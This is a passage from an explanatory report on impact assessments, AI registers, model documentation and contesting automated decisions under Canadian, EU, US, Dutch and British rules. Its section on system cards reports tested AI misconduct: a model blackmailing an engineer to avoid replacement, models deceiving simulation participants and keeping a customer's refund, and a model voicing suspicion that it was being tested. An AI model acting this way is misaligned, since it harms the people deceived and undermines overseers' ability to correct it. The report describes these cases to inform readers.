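Suppose a woman in Lagos applies to visit her sister in Toronto, and an officer refuses her. She could learn from the assessment that the software exists, what it is for and that it did not make the decision. She doesn't have to send anyone a request to find this out, and it is more than the applicant in the hiring case can learn about the supermarket's tool.

She could not learn how the software sorted her application or what rules it applied. The department withholds the detailed rules to prevent gaming. She also couldn't tell whether people from Nigeria reach the fast route less often than equally qualified people from elsewhere, which could happen if officers had been harder on Nigerians in the past. A department earns points on the questionnaire by answering that it has documented procedures for testing its data for bias, but the published answer does not include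 the test results.

A person affected by a decision would also have to find the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* requires departments to tell people that an automated system takes part in a decision and to give them a meaningful explanation afterwards. This does not direct them to the assessment, which is on a portal with thousands of data sets. According to the Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, people consulted for an earlier review of the directive asked for better assessments that are easier to find, and for a public register of systems. The government published a first register in November 2025, listing more than 400 AI systems, but had published only a few dozen assessments by then. The difference does not show how many assessments are missing, because many of the listed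 systems make no decisions about clients and don't need one.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires three kinds of deployer to make one before they first use a high-risk system: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The supermarket is none of these, so it never has to assess what its hiring tool does to applicants' rights, even though the Act classes the tool as high-risk. A town council would have to make that assessment before using the same tool.

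The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The third item is broad enough to cover bystanders. A university that monitors exams by webcam would have to consider a flatmate who walks into view, but it might not think of him. It could ask students who share flats, but doesn't have to. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A deployer may also reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one by the provider, even though the provider may not be familiar with student housing.

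The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, but the public gets much less. A public authority must register its use of the system in an EU database, and under the European Commission's *Annex VIII* its entry includes a summary of the findings. Banks and insurers do not have to register, so a borrower will not normally see even a summary of her bank's assessment. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database and, under *Article 49*, contain no summary.

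The duty starts in December 2027, like most of the Act's high-risk rules, but public authorities have until August 2030 to meet it for systems already in use when it starts. The people most likely to gain from a published summary, such as benefit claimants, may therefore wait longest for it.

### Other assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR already requires many European deployers to make a different assessment, called a data protection impact assessment, when they plan to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The article's examples include software that makes important decisions by systematically profiling people, so the supermarket probably needs an assessment for its hiring tool.

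The organisation has to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives only "where appropriate", and may put commercial interests or security first. The GDPR does not require it to publish the result of the assessment. It has to consult the data-protection authority in advance only if the risk would remain high despite its safeguards. According to *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, these assessments are not published and, in practice, do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

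The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let a deployer cite its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in its fundamental rights assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of several rights groups, accepts this where the two overlap, but warns that deployers may cite the data protection assessment and skip the questions it doesn't cover. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments. A welfare office could then report that its claimants' files are encrypted without checking whether the software wrongly cuts off people who move house often.

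The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, gives affected people a larger role in assessments. In November 2024 it adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing what an AI system does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the system's context to decide whether it needs a full assessment. They then identify and involve the people it may affect, judge how serious, widespread, reversible and probable each harm is, and draw up a plan to prevent or repair it. They repeat the work as the system changes. The method is voluntary, so affected people cannot demand that an organisation use it.

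In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget governs federal agencies' use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data quality, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. The memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments, but they must publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, which listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024, and a summary of any waivers they grant. The previous administration's memorandum also told agencies to notify people when AI had influenced a decision against them. The 2025 memorandum dropped that requirement but still requires agencies to offer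 human review and appeals. People may not think to use these if nobody has told them about the AI.

| | Who has to assess | Part of affected people | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments | Consultation earns a few points | The completed questionnaire |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Optional | A summary, only from public authorities |
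| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation whose processing is likely to be high-risk | Consultation "where appropriate" | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to publish |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | A main step of the method | Up to whoever uses it |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Consultation where appropriate | An inventory entry, without the assessment |

### An EU database without entries

As of December 2026, the EU database for high-risk systems does not exist yet. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission expected to set it up only in the second half of 2027. Lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk rules but not the article that requires registration, which Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists as formally applicable since 2 August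 2026. In practice, providers have nowhere to register, and they can argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027.

Once it opens, the database could be quite useful to job applicants. The provider of a hiring tool will have to enter its trade name, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is on sale. It will also have to upload the instructions for use, except for systems in policing, migration and some biometric uses. The applicant who scored 2.1 could then read the same instructions as the supermarket. If he read there that the provider had tested the tool only on single-column applications, he would have a good idea why his two-column one did badly.

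But he would need to know the tool's name. Only deployers that are public authorities have to register, so no entry would connect the tool with the supermarket. The notice the Act will require the supermarket to give doesn't have to include the tool's name or a link either. If the software company first sold its tool before December 2027, it may never have to register the tool.

Under *Article 71*, the database will also include systems that fall into a high-risk area but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. These entries deserve the closest reading, because the provider has excused itself from most of the Act's duties and nobody has checked its reasoning. The Commission wanted to abolish these entries, but Parliament and the national governments kept shorter versions. A provider still has to name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the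 countries where the system is in use.

The European Union justifies the cut as a way to reduce costs for systems that pose no significant risk, and points out that providers must still document their reasons and give them to authorities on request. EDRi replies that researchers, civil society and affected people will find it harder to check whether companies classify their systems correctly. EDRi seems right about outsiders. An applicant could read that a tool for ranking people performs "a narrow procedural task", but would have to persuade an authority to ask the company why it thinks so. The authority will at least know which companies to ask, which it might not have known under the Commission's proposal.

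### The Dutch and British registers

The Netherlands opened a national register of government algorithms in December 2022, after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm. The register began with a little over 100 entries and had about 1,000 by the second half of 2025. An entry typically describes an algorithm's purpose, its data, its legal basis and the role of humans, and lists any impact assessments.

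A register with many entries can still omit many systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5 per cent of these were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Registration had no general legal basis at the time, and some of the 433 were experiments or internal tools. Still, a claimant who found nothing in the register could not have concluded that no AI was involved. Similarly, job seekers in New York cannot rule out the use of AI when an employer's website has no audit.

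Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in and publish on a government website. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record begins with a short summary for general readers, followed by a longer part on the data, the human role, the risks, any impact assessments and how people can appeal. A good record is therefore more useful to an affected person than most of the documents described so far. The government made the standard compulsory for its departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Police forces and local councils can take part voluntarily, and departments can leave out sensitive details or whole tools for reasons such as national security.

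Anyone can use these registers, including a passer-by with no file or complaint. But people have to think of looking, and neither the Dutch nor the British scheme requires agencies to link to the register in their decision letters. Under French law, a letter about an administrative decision based on an algorithm must mention the algorithm, and the person can then ask for its rules and how they were applied. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this mention has been void. An agency could add a register link to such a mention with almost no extra effort.

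### Asking the people affected

Published figures on how often assessors consult affected people are scarce, and the rules give little reason to think they do so often. Consultation also doesn't guarantee influence. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) gives an example. Amsterdam's city government built a tool called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city took unusual care, testing and correcting the tool for bias, hiring outside experts, and presenting its plans to a council that advises it on welfare and includes people who receive benefits.

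The council objected to the project itself because its members saw little reason to treat applicants as suspects. Making the tool treat every group equally did not address that objection. The city went ahead with a trial on real applications. The early version had wrongly flagged migrants too often, and the corrected version flagged women and Dutch citizens too often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned the project in late 2023.

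Testing stopped Smart Check after the people affected had tried and failed to stop it. This is a reason to continue assessments after launch, using real results, because a questionnaire completed at the design stage could not have revealed the new bias. Participation also matters because the welfare recipients raised a question that a bias test can't answer, which was whether the city should have such a tool at all. A consultation leaves that question out if dropping the project isn't an option.

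### Who decides what counts as harm?

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) make a more basic criticism in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They argue that an "impact" is a measurable stand-in for a harm, chosen by the people who design and carry out the assessment. It may have little to do with what affected people go through. The supermarket could measure its hiring tool's impact by counting complaints, find three among thousands of applicants and report a low impact, even though applicants who didn't know about the tool would not have complained. In Canada, the department that wants the software judges how badly the software's decisions could hurt people, and that judgement helps to set the department's own duties. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues conclude that affected communities must take part in deciding what to measure.

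The legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expects companies to adapt assessments to their own ends even if nobody acts in bad faith. Compliance staff turn a vague duty to consider harm into forms and procedures that suit the business, and in time the company treats a completed form as proof that it has behaved well. Selbst still supports assessments because they also serve as a record of what a company knew, considered and decided. Regulators and the public can learn from that record how these systems work, perhaps even when the company learns nothing from its own assessment.

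A British case supports both the criticism and the defence. South Wales Police scanned the faces of crowds in Cardiff and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who was shopping nearby in December 2017 while the police were using the cameras, took the force to court. He was not on the list and nobody had stopped him. The force had carried out a data protection impact assessment, but had assumed in it that the scanning did not infringe the privacy rights of people like him. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the assessment was therefore deficient and that the use of the system was unlawful. The judges also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

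The force's own assessment helped Bridges show what the force had failed to consider. The assessment and the lawsuit led to new rules, under which the force later resumed scanning. In another case, campaigners used Britain's freedom-of-information law to obtain the welfare department's unpublished analysis of software that flags suspicious claims for benefit advances. The analysis showed that the software selected people unequally by age, disability and nationality, among other things.

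Records like these help affected people only if someone outside the organisation can obtain them. Freedom-of-information laws generally cover public bodies but not private companies. If the supermarket assessed its hiring tool and found that it marks down people who have been ill, an applicant could normally see the document only if a court ordered the supermarket to hand it over, or if an authority obtained it and acted. Under Article 27, public-sector deployers will have to publish a summary of each assessment. Extending that duty to private employers would be a modest change, and outsiders would then know which documents to ask for.

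## What does model documentation say about people who will never use the model?

Deployers can only assess the impact of an AI system if its provider tells them enough about it. Providers also publish some of this information in model cards, system cards and safety reports, which anyone can read. They write these documents mainly for customers, researchers and regulators, so people affected by a system have to work out which parts matter to them.

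### The model card of 2019

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages of documentation with each trained model. The format has nine sections, which cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, the metrics, the test data, the training data, the test results, ethical questions and any remaining caveats.

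Four of these sections concern affected groups. The "factors" section lists the groups for whom the model may work better or worse, such as people of a certain age or skin type. The "metrics" section explains which errors the developer measured and why. The operator of a surveillance system may worry most about people the system fails to detect, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false alarms. The "quantitative analyses" section gives separate results for each group and for combinations such as older women. The "ethical considerations" section identifies who might be harmed, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

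Mitchell and colleagues list "impacted individuals" among the intended readers of model cards and suggest that they could use a card to seek a remedy. One of their sample cards describes software that estimates how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. The software's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card also warns against fully automated moderation. Someone whose harmless comment was removed could have learned from the card about this fault, and that the website's moderation went against the developer's advice if no humans were involved.

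But she would have had to know which software the website used, and to trust the card. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and they also recommend outside audits. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024 (2024) repeats a concern that the format may suit practitioners and regulators better than people affected by a model's outputs.

### System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

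The largest developers now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and also cover a model's safeguards. They give severe dangers a prominent place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes the models as highly capable in two risk areas, cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. The generally available form has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would never have used the model, so these tests and safeguards serve non-users.

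Developers also test for harms to particular people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud. The contents list of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests for deception and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. But a hallucination rate is an average, so Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not have learned from it that ChatGPT was falsely describing him as a murderer.

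Anthropic counts both deception and cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, and rated the level of such behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 as low. Some of its earlier cards describe harm to third parties in detail. In a test for the Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, that model was more willing than earlier ones to deceive other participants in a simulation when told to pursue a single narrow goal. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

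These tests measure how a developer's own model behaves under chosen conditions. A software company that builds a hiring tool on the model adds its own instructions and data, so a good result in the model card does not show that the tool treats applicants fairly.

The model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes voiced suspicion that it was being tested. If that suspicion improved its behaviour, which this does not prove, its honesty towards an invented customer would be poor evidence of its honesty towards a real one. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

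### How much developers report

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. Stricter questions may explain part of the fall, since 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to publish. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

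Seven of the indicators concern a model's impact after release, and companies met 29 per cent of them on average. IBM and Writer each met six, Anthropic and Google each met two, and OpenAI met one. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI met none.

A company could meet all seven indicators and disclose nothing about harm to non-users. The indicators cover the main products that use the model, the number of users, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest corporate and government customers, and the model's benefits. None covers how many other people the model affects, or how. The customer lists could help a job applicant find out which model was used in a decision, but only if the employer or software company is among the five largest customers. Another indicator covers whether the developer gives users a way to submit feedback.

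Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that corporate customers demand information because they take on some of a model's risks. Job applicants also bear risks, but they lack corporate customers' bargaining power.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked more closely at how social effects were evaluated in 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on seven topics: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

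The comparison favours outsiders. A researcher who studies bias publishes a paper about bias, while a developer's report gets a zero for every topic it omits. The low scores for developers are informative even without the comparison. These are the average scores of four large companies on the topics closest to the concerns of non-users:

| | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance | Privacy | Data and moderation work |
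|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The last column concerns the people who label training data and review disturbing content. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06 per cent) covered their working conditions. Outsiders can't find out what a developer's contractors pay these workers, although they can test the developer's model for bias.

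Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies worry about toxic outputs because these damage their reputation, which bias and unequal performance affect less. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the scores, in which offensive content was the topic that developers covered most consistently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

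### What gets lost on the way to the applicant

From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the human oversight it needs. "When appropriate", they must also state how well the system performs for specific groups.

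Suppose the software company's tests show that its hiring tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. The company might leave this out of the instructions because it doesn't regard such people as a specific group. If it includes the finding, the supermarket learns of it but has no duty under Article 13 to tell anyone else, and need not mention it in its notice to applicants. Applicants may therefore never learn a fact that could explain hundreds of rejections, even if everyone follows the transparency rules. Publishing the instructions in the EU database should prevent this in some cases.

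Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, criticise the whole approach. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see original material such as data or minutes, from communication, in which an organisation describes in its own words what it keeps hidden. In communication, the organisation with most to lose chooses what others see, and outsiders cannot check its account. They compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted giving access to raw information but offered to explain its reasoning. They found that a provider could comply with the draft of Article 13 by supplying statistics about a system's outputs while revealing almost nothing about how the system works.

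System cards are open to the same criticism. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, describes the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as lengthy but notes that Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

Busuioc and colleagues accept that most people could not make sense of the raw material, but argue that journalists, researchers and regulators could, and could then raise the alarm for everyone else. The argument is persuasive for test data, from which an expert could recalculate the results for people with gaps in their work history. It is weaker for a large model's internal parameters, which even experts struggle to interpret.

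### Explanation cards

A personal explanation can mislead even if it is accurate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and gives her the counterfactual explanation that she would have got it with $14,000 in her account. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years.

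The explanation guarantees less than she thinks. Call her data *x*, the model's score for her *f(x)* and the pass mark *t*. The bank has found one nearby set of data, *x′*, for which *f(x′)* is at least *t*. But by the time she has saved the money she will be 34, and perhaps have a different income. Her plan works only if two further conditions hold:

- **Stability:** the score stays at or above *t* throughout a range around *x′*, so small changes in age or income do no harm.
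- **Monotonicity:** the score also stays at or above *t* if she saves more than the bank suggested.

Complex models can violate both conditions, and she cannot tell from the explanation whether the bank's model does.

Günther and colleagues therefore propose that the provider work out when the advice holds and print this in plain language on an explanation card. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger sum, as long as she doesn't open a current account. Her housing doesn't affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might.

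The provider still writes the card, so Busuioc and colleagues' objection applies. But the card's statements are specific enough that events could disprove them. If the applicant follows the card's advice and the bank refuses her again, though nothing else has changed, either the card was wrong or the bank has changed the model. The card can also expose a doubtful rule, since she might well ask why opening a current account could count against her.

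### When the system changes

Guarantees of this kind stop applying when the provider updates the model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when the same input produces a different output after an update and the people who rely on the system can't tell why. For example, a doctor may have learned when to trust a diagnostic tool, and an update can then make that experience misleading. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but many changes below that threshold can also alter results.

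Telling users about every change would overwhelm them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that organisations track several aspects of a system, such as its accuracy for particular groups, and notify people when a change passes a set threshold. They mainly have users in mind. An applicant whose score for the same application rose from 2.1 in March to 3.4 in May would have even less idea why than a user would. He could start to find out if each rejection email gave the tool's name and version.

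A model's name alone may not identify the version in use. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on its August updates, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT was getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while two other products kept the July version. A hiring company that said only that it used "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not be telling people which version it meant. The documentation changes too. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several errors in its *System Card* (2026) and listed the corrections in a changelog.

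Developers can also alter a model's answers without telling the customer at the time. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would do this for some requests related to AI development, and estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after protests from researchers. The policy was not aimed at hiring or lending, but a deployer that doesn't know about such an intervention can't tell affected people about it.

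### Published rules of behaviour

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Outsiders can compare a model's conduct with these rules, even if they never agreed to its terms of use.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. It calls Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the users Claude's "principals", whose instructions Claude should take into account. It says Claude should also consider the wellbeing of everyone else. When negotiating for a user, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but need not represent their interests. It should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

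OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in 2025, aims to prevent serious harm to users "or others". A model must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. It also should not gather scattered facts about someone in a way that creates a new and substantial threat to their privacy. It should apply consistent standards to people who differ only in characteristics such as age or ethnicity. The Spec's main honesty rule is about not misleading the user, so it protects a stranger who gets an email from an agent less clearly than Anthropic's rule does.

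Scott Shambaugh could have used either document, since the invented details in the agent's article about him are hard to reconcile with either company's rules. But he didn't know which model had written the article, a problem that agent identifiers could solve. The rules also describe a developer's aims and give third parties no contractual rights, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover its specialised models.

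Usage policies, by contrast, bind the customer. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 developers published which uses they permit and prohibit. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in employment, credit and some other areas without human review. If the supermarket's tool runs on an OpenAI model, an applicant whose application nobody read could report this to OpenAI but could not make it act.

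### Public safety reports

Two laws now require developers of the most powerful models to report on safety. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, they must publish a report before releasing a new model that states the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must separately publish a framework for managing such risks. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

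A risk is catastrophic under the Act if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it involves one of several listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people does not qualify. The report must also include a way for anyone, customer or not, to contact the developer, but the Act does not require the developer to answer. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

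In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Much of their reporting goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers that follow the voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and it can reach people who never chose to use a model. Wan and colleagues note that Google has added this risk to its own safety framework.

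The AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models, with a few exceptions, to publish a summary of their training data. A writer or photographer might learn from it that a developer used a website where their work appears. The code also requires developers to name a contact for outside complaints, but only for those from copyright holders.

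## What does one person need in order to show that a decision was wrong?

Model cards and safety reports describe a system in general, but a borrower who thinks a bank wrongly refused her a loan needs evidence about her own case. Legal rights to an explanation are partly meant to help people like her. But in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual kinds of explanation are a poor basis for contesting a decision.

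### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is "normatively correct" if it lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't.

Nobody knows *y* in advance, so the bank works with probabilities and sets a threshold, τ, for how likely repayment must be. Suppose it sets τ at 0.75. Let *x* be the true facts about the borrower that the bank considers, such as her income and debts, and let *p(x)* be the real probability that someone with those facts repays. An "epistemically correct" decision then follows this rule:

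Lend if *p(x)* > τ, and otherwise refuse.

Such a decision can still turn out badly. A borrower with a 90 per cent chance of repaying may lose her job and default, but the bank accepted that risk when it set the threshold.

The bank doesn't know *p(x)* either. It has a model that estimates the probability, *p̂*, and a record of the borrower, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. Its actual rule is therefore:

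Lend if *p̂(x̃)* > τ, and otherwise refuse.

A borrower can contest a refusal if a fault in the model or the record changed the result. She can also argue that she would repay, even if the facts on the bank's form suggest otherwise. Most such disputes never reach court, and a bank that has broken its own rule has little reason to defend the result.

This account doesn't cover decisions that follow a bad rule. The supermarket tool's penalty for gaps in a work history, for example, may be accurate and still unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues set objections to such rules aside because research on fairness already deals with them. They also assume that both sides want an accurate decision, but an employer with plenty of applicants doesn't always want one.

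### Why explanations reveal only an error nearby

A borrower who can't see the model can compare an explanation with her own sense of how lending should work. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a set of 1,000 German credit records. A model refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks, but would have accepted a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more should hardly make anyone a better risk, so the model has made a mistake. But the counterfactual explanation does not show which result is the mistake. The model may have been right to refuse 1,344 marks and wrong to accept 1,382. (The researchers had let this model follow its training data too closely. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.)

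Two other common methods have the same limit. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) feeds the model many small variations of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which way each factor pushes the score for similar people. In the German example, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, although a larger loan should normally be riskier. Anchors finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same result. A second model in the study refused everyone with a certain kind of current account who wanted a loan for longer than 31 months. A borrower with good savings might think her savings should outweigh the length of the loan.

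According to Freiesleben and colleagues, such a conflict proves at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the borrower's case, even if her expectation is correct. An example adapted from theirs shows why. Each borrower has a rating between 0 and 1 that equals the real chance of repayment, and the bank should lend to anyone rated above 0.5. The bank's faulty model estimates that chance as double the rating when the rating is below 0.5, but from 0.5 up, its estimate falls as the rating rises.

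| Rating and real chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

The borrower at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough. She rightly finds this odd, but the mistake was lending to the person at 0.26. The bank was correct to refuse her. For the borrower at 0.60, LIME would show that a better rating lowers the estimate. That is absurd, yet the bank is right to lend to this borrower and to everyone with a similar rating. For the borrower at 0.55, an anchor would show that the model lends to everyone nearby, including the person at 0.49. The bank should refuse that person, but its decision at 0.55 is correct.

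Almost every model makes some mistakes, so a bank can admit that its model got a similar case wrong and still stand by its decision to refuse a loan. An odd explanation gives the borrower a reason to look further, but she needs other evidence to overturn the refusal.

Explanations are more useful when the law forbids a factor. A job applicant who learns that the employer would have interviewed him if he were white has grounds for a challenge, without having to prove that the employer misjudged his ability. Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. But the employer chooses which counterfactual to give, and is unlikely to choose one that reveals discrimination. Checking each factor separately can also miss discrimination. A tool that rejects a black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her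 if she were a white man. With ten forbidden factors of two values each, there are 1,023 other combinations to check.

### A wrong income in the file

Mistakes in the record are the simplest ground for overturning a decision. Suppose the bank uses this invented formula, with monthly income and total debt in thousands of euros:

*p̂* = 0.30 + 0.20 × income − 0.02 × debt

The borrower earns €3,000 a month and owes €5,000. The bank has her income as €2,300, copied from an old application. Its estimate is 0.30 + 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.66, which is below 0.75, so the bank refuses her. With her true income the estimate would be 0.80, and she would get the loan.

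The bank sends her a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she would have got the loan if her income had been €500 a month higher. This is true for the income in the bank's file, €2,300, since €2,800 gives an estimate of 0.76. But she adds the €500 to her real income of €3,000, concludes that she needs €3,500, and starts looking for a better-paid job. If the letter had also given the income in the file, she would have noticed the mistake at once.

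The bank could just as truthfully have told her that she would have got the loan with no debts, which also gives 0.76 and doesn't mention her income. She could have spotted the error without seeing the record only if the bank had named the income target of €2,800, because she already earns more than that. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that it is easier and safer for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

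The borrower must also show that the mistake mattered. If she had earned only €2,700, the record would still be wrong, but the corrected estimate of 0.74 would leave her just below the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. She could enter her actual income of €3,000, get 0.80, and send the bank the result with her payslips. Her argument assumes that the model is correct, but the bank can hardly object to that, because it relies on the model for all its other decisions.

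### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model usually involves random steps and choices that developers could reasonably have made differently. If they repeat the process, they often get a model with almost the same overall accuracy but different results for particular people. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

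Suppose the bank builds 100 such models, and 62 would refuse the borrower while 38 would lend to her. If lending is correct, 62 models are wrong about her. If refusing is correct, 38 are wrong. In either case at least 38 per cent of the models misjudge her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule that, for a model drawn at random from this process:

Probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

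The rule assumes that her record is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others.

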